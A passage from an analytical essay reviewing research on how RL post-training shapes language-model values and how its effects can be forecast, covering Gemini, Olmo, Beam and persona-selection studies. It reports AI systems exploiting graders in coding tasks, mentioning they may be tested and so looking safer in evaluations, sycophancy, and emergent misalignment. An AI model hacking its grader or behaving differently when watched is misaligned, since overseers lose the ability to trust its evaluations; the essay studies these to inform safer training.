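Even if the ceiling that Yue and colleagues propose is real, it allows a wide range of outcomes. Their 7B base model solved 10% of the held-out problems with one attempt and 69% with 256, so single-attempt accuracy after RL could have been anything up to 69% without exceeding the ceiling. The six algorithms they tested reached between 24% and 28%. The choice of algorithm evidently mattered little, but all six runs used the same problems and the same reward, and those choices made the largest differences in other experiments.

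A ceiling is even less informative about how a model will behave. Correct answers to competition problems are scarce, so a model's failure to find one in 256 attempts is informative. But most models could probably produce flattery, unnecessary questions and weak test functions within a few hundred attempts at a suitable prompt. The LeetCode model could already exploit its grader before RL, so the ceiling didn't rule out any of the hacking rates it ended up with, which ranged from 0% to 79%.

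The count of successes is more useful for ruling out behaviours. If a harmful behaviour is expected to appear 0.1 times in an entire planned run, a developer has some reason to expect that RL won't make it common. That reasoning holds only if SFT doesn't make the behaviour more likely first, the reward doesn't give partial credit for steps towards it, and the tasks don't reinforce a broader habit that includes it.

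## Are values and safety behaviour settled before RL begins?

Even when RL could change a behaviour, it may not change it much in practice. Some recent evidence suggests that RL often has very little effect on a model's honesty or safety.

### Gemini without RL

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied SFT with Gemini's data mixture to pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as RL. The team's paper, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, attributes most safety-relevant properties to the combination of pretraining and SFT, a result the team had not expected.

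The tests covered:

- choices in short alignment dilemmas, and how often the model seemed aware of being in a test
- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful
- ODCV, a benchmark of whether agents break rules to reach a target
- cheating on a programming task
- behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio

The team describes the two sets of scores as "remarkably similar" across these tests. The programming result is probably the most informative. The model had to speed up an algorithm, and a timing script it couldn't edit measured the speedup. If RL had taught the production models to hack, they should have cheated more often than the SFT-only models.

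The result on user prompts is weaker because language models graded the responses, and the team expects many of their flags to be false alarms. False alarms make two rates look more alike. If a grader flags every bad response and 10% of good ones, true rates of 1% and 3% will appear as 10.9% and 12.7%.

The team warns against extending its claim to other model families and notes that future versions of Gemini may differ. The finding also depends on the RL that Google DeepMind used. One reader of the post suggested that the company might just be bad at safety RL, in which case we would learn more from the comparison about Gemini's training than about RL in general.

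### Olmo 3 changes at every stage

Researchers can study Olmo 3 more closely because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. In *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave checkpoints of the 32B model 444 prompts from safety benchmarks and counted how often the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be being tested. An earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute had found that refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in responses with such remarks, which means that a model like this looks safer in tests than it is in use.

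At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's reasoning traces contained such a remark. The rate rose substantially in SFT, fell sharply after preference tuning with DPO, and rose again in RL, which started from the DPO checkpoint. Over the RL run, it grew by a factor of about 1.5 on average across five benchmarks. Olmo 3.1, which had the same earlier training but about three more weeks of RL, made these remarks roughly twice as often as Olmo 3.

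This shows that SFT does not settle everything relevant to safety. It also shows that comparing only an SFT checkpoint with a finished model can understate the changes between them, because a fall in one stage and a rise in the next can partly cancel out.

The SFT data explains much of the first rise. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example responses, and on 6,735 safety prompts, 21% of its responses mentioned the possibility of a test. In the DPO data for the same prompts, the figure was 8% for the preferred responses and 1.6% for the rejected ones. DPO suppressed these remarks even though they were more common in the preferred responses. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that this happened because even the preferred responses contained fewer of them than the SFT data.

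R1 had been through extensive RL, so a habit Olmo learned in SFT may have begun in R1's RL. If Gemini's SFT data also includes responses from RL-trained models, some habits that appear to come from SFT in the Gemini comparison would have first arisen in RL.

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct became stronger during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and weaker during preference tuning (DPO). Most of the drop came from the model refusing less often, so it may not reflect a broader change in values. Ai2, which developed Olmo, similarly reports that preference tuning made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

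However, later preference tuning doesn't always undo earlier safety training. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to train tool-using agents first to avoid harmful actions and then to be more helpful. The effect of the safety training persisted through the second stage, unlike in earlier work. Both stages used DPO, so the experiment didn't test whether the safety training would survive RL that rewarded a harmful action.

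### Small changes under accurate rewards

If the tasks and the grader give no advantage to bad behaviour, RL seems to disturb existing values less than SFT does. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on mathematics and programming, using either SFT or GRPO with automatically checked answers. They then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking.

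| Further training | Average change | Results that shifted | Results equivalent to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.96 points | 18 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| RL | 1.53 points | 3 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

A result counted as equivalent if the change was reliably within 5 points. The other ten results in each row were too uncertain to classify. All three shifts under RL were in Llama 3.1 8B. It became better at refusing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but gave more answers about things that don't exist.

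Under SFT, 28 of the 60 results improved and 30 got worse. Adding a KL penalty to SFT made both the good and bad changes smaller. In tests on two of the models, the average change fell from 4.68 points without a penalty to 2.29 at β = 0.5, which was still more than RL caused. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that RL tends to stay close to its starting policy.

The small average change for RL may understate the effect of training, because each of the 60 results averages a model's change after mathematics training with its change after programming training, and an increase in one would partly cancel a decrease in the other. The SFT results are averaged the same way, though, so averaging is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the methods.

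The study measures how much RL disturbs values that the reward doesn't target. Models were rewarded for verified answers in mathematics and code, so sycophancy or power-seeking would not obviously have raised their scores. Rewards that favour bad conduct can disturb values much more. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to hack production coding environments then misbehaved in other settings.

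RL can also improve a model's behaviour when developers design it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small share of realistic conversations to its usual RL. OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and acceptance of correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

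Training on the health conversations alone also improved results outside health. Training without any health or science data still improved the health results. The trained model was also harder to destabilise with adversarial prompts or harmful fine-tuning. The Decoder's account doesn't identify the checkpoint that RL started from. It also doesn't give the size of the improvements, so the count of 44 is evidence of a broad effect but not necessarily a large one.

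Beam's drop in wrong answers to questions it should have declined suggests that targeted RL can also have large effects on particular habits. So ordinary RL could leave most values alone even if a modest change in the tasks or the reward would alter them.

### Did SFT teach the behaviour or bring it out?

The Gemini study can't establish that Gemini's values were settled in pretraining, because its measurements begin after SFT and don't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. For example, SFT might teach a base model to refuse dangerous requests, and RL might never change that habit. The pretrained weights still wouldn't have determined it, because a developer could have given the same base model different SFT examples.

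An experimenter can separate the effects of pretraining and SFT by keeping the base model fixed and varying the SFT data, or by keeping the SFT data fixed and varying pretraining. Both could matter a great deal, since SFT might be necessary for a trait to appear even if most of what it brings out was already in the base model.

*Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* gives some evidence for this last possibility. The researchers tried to remove particular habits from Olmo by deleting the SFT examples that seemed responsible. Deleting the 10% of documents that their methods selected didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern". Training on only a narrow part of the data also reproduced most of Olmo's general assistant-like behaviours.

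If a narrow set of examples can produce a whole style of conversation, SFT probably isn't teaching each habit separately. The base model may already associate the habits, so that training on a few of them brings out the rest. A forecaster would then need to know which associations the base model contains and which of them the SFT data will trigger.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) offers two versions of this explanation, both hypotheses, for why some traits survive filtering in Gemini. In the first, the model learns about a Gemini character from its pretraining data, and SFT examples that identify it as Gemini bring out the rest of that character's traits. In the second, the SFT data left after filtering fits an assistant with the unwanted trait better than it fits any alternative. The first gives pretraining a larger role.

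Olmo's midtraining data already included instructions and reasoning traces. Nathan Lambert, who used to lead Olmo's post-training, sees the distinction between midtraining and SFT as increasingly blurred, according to Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research. A behaviour that SFT seems to bring out of the "base" model may therefore come from SFT-like examples in its midtraining data.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

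*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether pretraining affects later values. The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. One model had ordinary data, and another had the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

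The team then gave the models scenarios with two actions to choose from. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations from the first set of questions but not from the second.

| Material about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
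|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, using data from Olmo 3, but their pretraining still had a substantial effect. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model with ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with extra good examples. The gap fell from 36 points in the base models to 25, though this comparison is approximate because the prompt also changed.

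A forecast from the base models' scores would also have ranked two of the models in the wrong order. The model pretrained on extra examples of bad behaviour scored worst before post-training, but afterwards it scored better than the model pretrained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target.

The good examples worked about as well when they were added only at the end of pretraining. After post-training, a model that had seen them from the start chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen a tenth as much of this data, all in the last 1% of base-model training.

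The main weakness is the test, which consisted of multiple-choice questions about fictional situations. The models were too small for realistic tests with tools, and the team trained each version only once. The team also didn't run RL, so the results show that the effects of pretraining can survive SFT and DPO, but not that they can survive a long RL run.

The team also found that good examples in pretraining didn't protect a model from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. O'Brien says the harmful supervised fine-tuning data consisted of risky advice. The paper reports that the benefits did survive further training on harmless data, so the effects of good pretraining can last through ordinary training and still be undone by later examples of bad behaviour. O'Brien's team has since had modest success with midtraining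 that tries to explain away bad behaviour in advance, but doesn't consider the method ready for production.

### What survived reasoning RL at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) added the missing RL stage and tested a stronger model. The researchers made three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another trained on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third skipped this step. Each copy then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

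On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The effect mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. On five of seven chat tests, the model trained on examples of good AI behaviour scored about the same as the one trained on examples of bad behaviour. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, but the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both scored at least as well as the model trained without the extra documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well.

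The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents, including tests that invited them to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks. The good examples led to the best score on some of these tests and the worst on another.

RL changed scores on the chat and agent tests more than the documents did. Scores improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail, even though the RL tasks weren't about safety. Elcock and colleagues found only small changes, but their models, unlike OpenAI's, had already been through alignment training and perhaps had less room to improve.

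OpenAI's results don't rule out a strong influence from pretraining. The extra documents came after pretraining, all from one synthetic dataset, and their roughly 340 million tokens may have been too few. But the results do give reason to doubt that a score on questions close to the training documents will predict how an RL-trained model treats people or uses tools.

### Choosing among characters

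*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, 2026) proposes that pretraining could supply traits and later training could select them. In this theory, a base model learns to simulate many characters because predicting text requires predicting what different people would write. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the trained model behaves.

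This theory would explain why narrow training can have broad effects. If SFT trains a model to insert security flaws that nobody asked for, the examples fit a malicious or careless character better than a helpful one, and such characters also tend to do other harmful things. The theory also fits the success of inoculation prompting, where the training prompts request the flaws, since a helpful character might insert them on request.

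Earlier work on GPT-4o found an internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Other researchers found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters and already exists in the base models.

One strict version of the theory treats each training example as evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose a base model considers only a benign character and a malicious one, and each training example is k times as likely to come from the malicious one. After n independent examples, Bayes' rule gives

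$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{benign}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})}\times k^n$$

If the benign character starts out 1,000 times as likely and k is 1.1, the malicious character overtakes it after 73 bad examples. If better pretraining makes the benign character a million times as likely, the malicious character overtakes it after 145, so in this toy calculation, making the malicious character 1,000 times rarer only doubles the number of bad examples needed. This may be why good examples in pretraining didn't prevent emergent misalignment, although Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong to fit the evidence.

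The theory implies that base weights contain information about which characters are available and which traits go together. The character the developer ends up with could still depend on later training, since different SFT datasets or different RL rewards could select different characters from the same base model.

### Can RL go beyond the characters?

Marks and colleagues don't claim that characters explain all of a model's behaviour. They describe a test in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it strongly dislikes. The text ends just before the result. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 gave the preferred outcome a probability of 88% and the other 1%, even though the user, not the Assistant, was speaking. Across many variants, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

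Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's speech. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to other characters, or the underlying network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the existing evidence settles which explanation is right.

Post-training could also produce new behaviour by making a model switch between characters it already has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to the second character whenever the subject comes up. The resulting model would be deceptive even though neither character was lying.

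The essay *How Does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that describing training as selecting a character stops being accurate under strong RL, because RL favours whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would do it. Its main evidence is that models' written reasoning can become harder for people to read under heavy RL, which would be surprising if training only selected a more helpful character.

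The objection is reasonable, but unreadable reasoning is not direct evidence of new values. A model could use strange shorthand and still treat users the same way. Marks and colleagues also note that the network may treat its reasoning as a tool for producing the Assistant's answer rather than as something the Assistant says. The growth of grader-following over o3's RL run is more relevant, since it concerns what the model's actions respond to. Even so, a character who does whatever the grader wants could plausibly come from pretraining.

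Marks and colleagues accept that RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it did in game-playing systems. They expect more post-training to create more opportunities for this in language models. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they didn't find that their theory became a worse guide to how AI assistants behave.

The amount of RL is hard to compare across these studies. Tice and colleagues used no RL, and Elcock and colleagues adapted small models to one kind of task at a time. Google DeepMind's comparison covers the full production recipe but doesn't test more RL or a different reward. A more direct test would be to run RL on the SFT-only Gemini models for increasing lengths of time, under several realistic rewards, and check when their behaviour begins to differ from the SFT checkpoint's.

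## How well can the outcome be forecast?

The Gemini comparison suggests that developers could learn most of what matters from the SFT checkpoint. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* found this only partly true of Beam. The SFT checkpoint helped predict behaviour after RL, but RL made some behaviours much more or much less common. The team's forecasts improved when it also measured how highly the reward function scored each behaviour. Other methods use less information than this, or add results from RL runs.

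### The starting model alone

Someone who has only a checkpoint can measure its accuracy and entropy. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested both as predictors. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions and saved checkpoints after 1 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint with the same 400 updates of GRPO, with no KL penalty. The table shows averages over three seeds.

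| Passes through SFT data | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst one for RL. The rank correlation with the best pass@10 was +0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for pass@1. By these figures, pass@1 is slightly more informative than entropy if one knows that its correlation is negative, although Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is the better guide.

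Neither correlation seems to hold generally. The same procedure on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gave four checkpoints that peaked within three points of each other, and the one with the highest entropy did worst. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference between the two models to the share of rollout groups that carry a learning signal. With eight rollouts per group, more than half of the groups contain only failures once pass@1 drops below 8.3%. The DeepSeek checkpoints began at 35% or higher and stayed above 8.3%. The most heavily fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint fell to 2% by update 200 in one seed, and at that rate about 85% of groups contain only failures.

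This explains the collapse better than it predicts it, because every Qwen checkpoint started above 8.3% and the one that collapsed started furthest above it. The size of the effect also depends on the measurement. In a fuller test after RL, the most lightly fine-tuned checkpoint had a pass@10 of 59.7% and the most heavily fine-tuned had 55.3%, a much smaller gap than the table shows. The checkpoint fine-tuned for 1.9 passes did best, at 64.3%, although its entropy was below the authors' suggested warning level of 0.18.

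They also cite a larger comparison by Kang and colleagues, in which pass@64 and a measure of generalisation together explained 94% of the variation in performance after RL. Pass@64 would have helped little here, because it ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2% across the Qwen checkpoints. All these measures concern whether a model will get better at its task. High entropy could help a checkpoint learn either honest solutions or exploits.

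### Features and characters already in the model

A model's activations give some evidence about what it will learn. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt had a certain feature and negative text when it didn't. In one task the feature was a film rating above 6 out of 10. The irrelevant word "review" appeared in exactly the same training prompts as these high ratings, so the model could earn full reward by relying on either feature. RL started from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

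Before RL, the team measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each feature from the model's activations. When the intended feature was easier to detect than the irrelevant one, the trained model was more likely to rely on it. This is a success for static analysis because it predicts behaviour that the training reward doesn't determine, namely how the model responds to new prompts where the two features no longer occur together.

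But the training data could override the preference. Cruz and colleagues added training prompts that had the irrelevant feature without the intended one. For the easiest intended feature, the model did well on new prompts of this kind without any such counterexamples in training. For three harder features, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. Forecasting the outcome therefore requires the data as well as the activations. The team studied one pair of features at a time and discarded runs that failed to learn the basic task. No one seems to have run a comparable test on a large model trained with a modern RL recipe.

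Activations also contain information about the characters a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and averaged their activations in each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default assistant. When the team shifted the activations of two base models in this direction, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often in religious terms.

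The assistant's character therefore seems to draw on characters the model learned in pretraining, which fits the persona selection model. But Lu and colleagues found the direction in chat models and then applied it to base models. Someone with only the base model wouldn't have known which of its many directions developers would later strengthen.

The axis is also a rough guide to behaviour. A chat model's position on it in one reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the next request, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. These results don't measure the effect of further training. Even with the same set of characters to start from, rewarding a model for finishing tasks by any means could favour different ones than rewarding it for honesty.

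### Adding the reward

Reflection's method measures how common a behaviour is at the SFT checkpoint and how much better it scores there than the alternatives, then combines the two. Suppose the behaviour appears in a share π of rollouts, and those rollouts score g standard deviations higher than the others in the same group. The group's average score is closer to that of the more common kind of rollout, so rollouts with the behaviour have an average advantage of (1 − π)g and the others have −πg.

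As in the policy-gradient equation, each kind's log-weight changes in proportion to its share multiplied by its advantage:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{with}} = \kappa\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)g \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{without}} = -\kappa\eta\,(1-\pi)\pi g$$

The constant κη captures how fast the training recipe changes the model. The behaviour's log-odds, L, are the difference between the two log-weights, so over each batch they change by

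$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

A behaviour spreads if g is positive and dies out if g is negative. If g is close to zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was after SFT. A few dozen scored groups are enough to estimate π and g before training starts. The team estimated κη from one completed run and reused it for the others.

As an example, suppose a chatbot uses a rigid template in 20% of its answers, and the grader scores those answers 0.1 higher on average. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, then g is +0.5. The developer notices this and deducts 0.2 from every templated answer. These answers now score 0.1 lower than the others, and g becomes −0.5. If g stays constant, the equation has an exact solution:

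$$L_t + \sinh L_t = L_0 + \sinh L_0 + \kappa\eta\,g\,t$$

With an invented value of 0.05 for κη, the forecasts are:

| Batches | Templated answers, original reward | Templated answers, with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 41% | 12% |
| 400 | 90% | 5% |

Both forecasts start from the same checkpoint with the same habit, so anyone who measured only how common the template was would have given the same answer for both.

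### How well did Beam's equations do?

Reflection's main test used a companion equation for the reward itself:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

Here R is the average reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group of rollouts. The average reward rises quickly while some rollouts get much higher rewards than others, and more slowly as their rewards become similar. For a pass/fail reward, σ_R is 0.5 when half the rollouts pass and 0.14 when 98% do.

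The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains in each part of the reward across 318 post-training runs. The pass@k ceiling alone had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual gains. The report's predictions therefore explain 62% of the variation, compared with 21% for the ceiling, which is a large improvement for so few measurements. All the runs came from one company's post-training work, so the result doesn't show that κη would predict gains under another developer's recipe.

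There is less evidence that conduct can be forecast. The behaviour equation correctly predicted whether certain misbehaviours would increase or decrease under different reward functions, and the team used such forecasts to reduce templated answers and unnecessary formatting. But the report gives no overall accuracy for these forecasts. The behaviours it names are also easy to spot and common enough to measure before RL, unlike many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers.

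A correct forecast of reward can also be a poor forecast of quality. In Reflection's first recipe for conversation, the model's score in a separate comparison with other models peaked early, then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. An earlier reward for factual questions scored confident right answers higher than hedged ones, and the policy learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording. A sample taken before RL may contain no examples of such exploits.

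### Where the growth equation can mislead

The behaviour equation can forecast a change in the wrong direction because it compares one behaviour with all the others combined. In the pass/fail version of the coding example, the model starts with 70% honest solutions, 5% exploits and 25% failures. Exploits always pass, while the other responses pass about 74% of the time, so g is positive and the equation forecasts more exploits. But in the exact gradient calculation for the same example, exploits fell from 5% to 1.3%, because honest solutions were more common and grew faster. To forecast this fall, a forecaster would have to track honest solutions and failures separately.

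The predicted speed of change is also uncertain, especially for rare behaviours. With a pass/fail reward, passing is itself a behaviour, so both of Beam's equations apply to it. Both predict that passing becomes more common, but at different speeds. At a pass rate of 50%, the log-odds of passing grow twice as fast under the reward equation as under the behaviour equation. At 1%, they grow about 50 times as fast.

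The reward and behaviour equations rest on different simplifications. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training in which each step exactly solves a small optimisation problem with a KL penalty. Its formula for the log-odds of success, when applied to GRPO's advantages, has the same form as Beam's reward equation. The behaviour equation follows the simple policy gradient, which gives rare responses little influence. The test on 318 runs used the reward equation, so it provides little support for the timing that the behaviour equation predicts for rare behaviours.

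An average can also hide a few responses with very high rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives an exact formula for how much a behaviour changes at the optimum under a KL penalty. If b is 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, its share changes by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(b,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

Both terms are averages over the starting model's own responses, so this forecast can be computed from just the starting model, the reward and β, without any training.

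Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering. Of these, 99% get a reward of 0.4 and 1% get 1.0, while every other answer gets 0.5. Flattery scores worse on average, and at β = 0.5 its share at the optimum falls to 8.5%. At β = 0.1 its share rises to 17%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few flattering answers that score 1.0. These are one in a thousand of all the model's answers, so a small sample could easily miss them and lead to a wrong forecast that flattery will decline at β = 0.1.

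### Forecasts from preference data

Developers can examine preference-tuning data before training starts. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* used this data to forecast the effects of the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which starts from an SFT checkpoint. For each pair of responses, the researchers subtracted the model's activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred one. They then measured how closely these differences aligned with directions that represent particular values. Without any training, this measure predicted how values would change in DPO with a rank correlation of 0.741.

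The researchers think the method is probably just detecting the fall in refusals behind most of the change. When many values rise or fall with refusal, a forecaster who gets the direction of refusal right will rank most of them correctly. A correlation across many values can therefore reflect little more than one correct prediction.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* uses a similar approach to forecast which behaviours DPO will strengthen or suppress, and reports an R² of 0.9. It mainly used the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo. To test the method, the team added references to goblins to some of the responses. A model trained on this data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers in unrelated contexts, and the method found the cause in the data.

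The method can also find problems that nobody has thought to test for. Overall sycophancy stayed about the same after DPO, but the model began to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. It also produced many more web links, most of them invented, in answers on sensitive topics. The team could only partly fix these two problems, even with a good forecast.

Goodfire presents its method as a way to predict the effects of RL, but its experiments used DPO, and it has only planned to extend the method to RL with automatically checked answers. The extension may be difficult. Ai2 (2026) points out that Goodfire could trace problems to individual examples because all the preferred and rejected responses were public. In RL, the model writes its own training responses, and the responses it writes for update 500 depend on what it learned in the first 499. Before training, a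 developer can read the prompts and the grader but can sample responses only from the starting model.

### Forecasts from runs with other rewards

A developer who has already trained several models from the same checkpoint can use them to predict the next one. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, combine policies trained on different rewards to imitate a policy trained on a new reward. Their method follows from the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights α_k, that formula links the optimal new policy to the existing policies π_k:

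$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = \sum_k \alpha_k \log\frac{\pi_k(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Suppose training for correctness made a response eight times as likely, and training for brevity made it half as likely. Under a reward that gives each a weight of 0.5, the response would be √8 × √0.5 = 2 times as likely, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The method approximates this by applying the rule to one token at a time. It estimates each reward's weight from a small sample of responses scored with the new reward.

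The experiments started from the released Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. In mathematics, the team forecast the result of training for both correct answers and a chosen response length. The combined policy's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of that of a model trained for both, and its average response length was within 15 tokens.

In a wider test with 32 combined rewards and GRPO, the median forecast error was 28% of the reward gain from RL, or 19% with the true weights. For comparison, a second RL run with a different seed differed from the first by 12%.

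Training on a new reward is generally harder to forecast when the reward isn't a combination of old ones, although one such forecast came closer to the real policy than a second RL run did. That forecast used policies trained on five small reward models to predict the result of training on a larger one from the same family. The team devised a coverage score, which measures how well changes in the existing policies account for the new reward on the sample. They then hid each policy in turn and predicted it from the others. A prediction failed if it neither recovered half of the reward gain nor ended up closer to the real policy than the starting model was. Low coverage was a useful warning, since 15 of 27 predictions with low coverage failed, compared with 3 of 23 with high coverage.

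Coverage comes from the same small sample, so if the sample misses a rare exploit of the new reward, coverage can be high and the forecast still wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues also kept the training prompts fixed and used small models. The theory assumes a KL penalty and training that reaches the optimum, and many current training recipes meet neither assumption.

### Forecasts from the start of the same run

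Another option is to begin the planned run, stop early and extrapolate. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the starting weights from the RL-trained ones and split each resulting matrix into separate directions of change. The largest direction alone, scaled up to the size of the full change, reproduced about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance. It also moved almost in a straight line during training. Neither pattern appeared in SFT or distillation.

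The team used these patterns to predict the final weights from early checkpoints. The main test started from a true base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and used three RL algorithms, including RLOO, another relative of GRPO. These are average scores on six reasoning benchmarks:

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | Forecast made at 40% | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
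| GRPO | 45.3% | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| RLOO | 46.4% | 48.5% | 50.8% |

The forecast captured nearly all of the remaining improvement under DAPO, two-thirds under GRPO and about half under RLOO. Forecasts made after only 10% of training captured between a third and a half. The unassisted checkpoints at 40% of training already had 87% to 91% of final performance, so the figure Cai and colleagues emphasise for their method, about 96% or more, is less impressive than it sounds. They also seem to express accuracy as a fraction of the fully trained model's, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

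Extrapolation works only if the rest of the run resembles the beginning. In the toy coding example with rewards of 0.8 and 1.0, exploits became rarer at first and took over much later. Extending the early trend in a straight line would have led to a forecast that they would disappear. Beam's equation gets the eventual direction right here, since exploits score higher than the average of the alternatives. Cai and colleagues tested reasoning accuracy, which tends to improve steadily, rather than conduct.

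### Does a forecast need to run the training?

The opening section's strongest claim was that analysis of the base model can't predict behaviour after RL without a model of the training. The evidence mostly supports this claim for conduct. For example, hacking rates differed widely in the LeetCode experiments. The clearest successes of base-model analysis, such as pass@k for mathematics and pretraining loss for chess, predict how well a model will perform when the training recipe stays much the same.

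But modelling the training can take little compute. With Beam's method, a developer samples a few dozen groups from the starting model, scores them with the planned reward and puts two numbers into an equation. The sign of g is enough to forecast the direction of a change. Forecasting how far the change will go also requires κη, a constant that comes from at least one earlier run with a similar recipe.

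This suggests that the main thing missing from the weights is the reward, rather than a detailed simulation of every update. The forecaster still needs to know much of the training recipe. Changing β reversed the direction of the forecast in the flattery example, and the learning rate also mattered in the experiments that counted successful groups.

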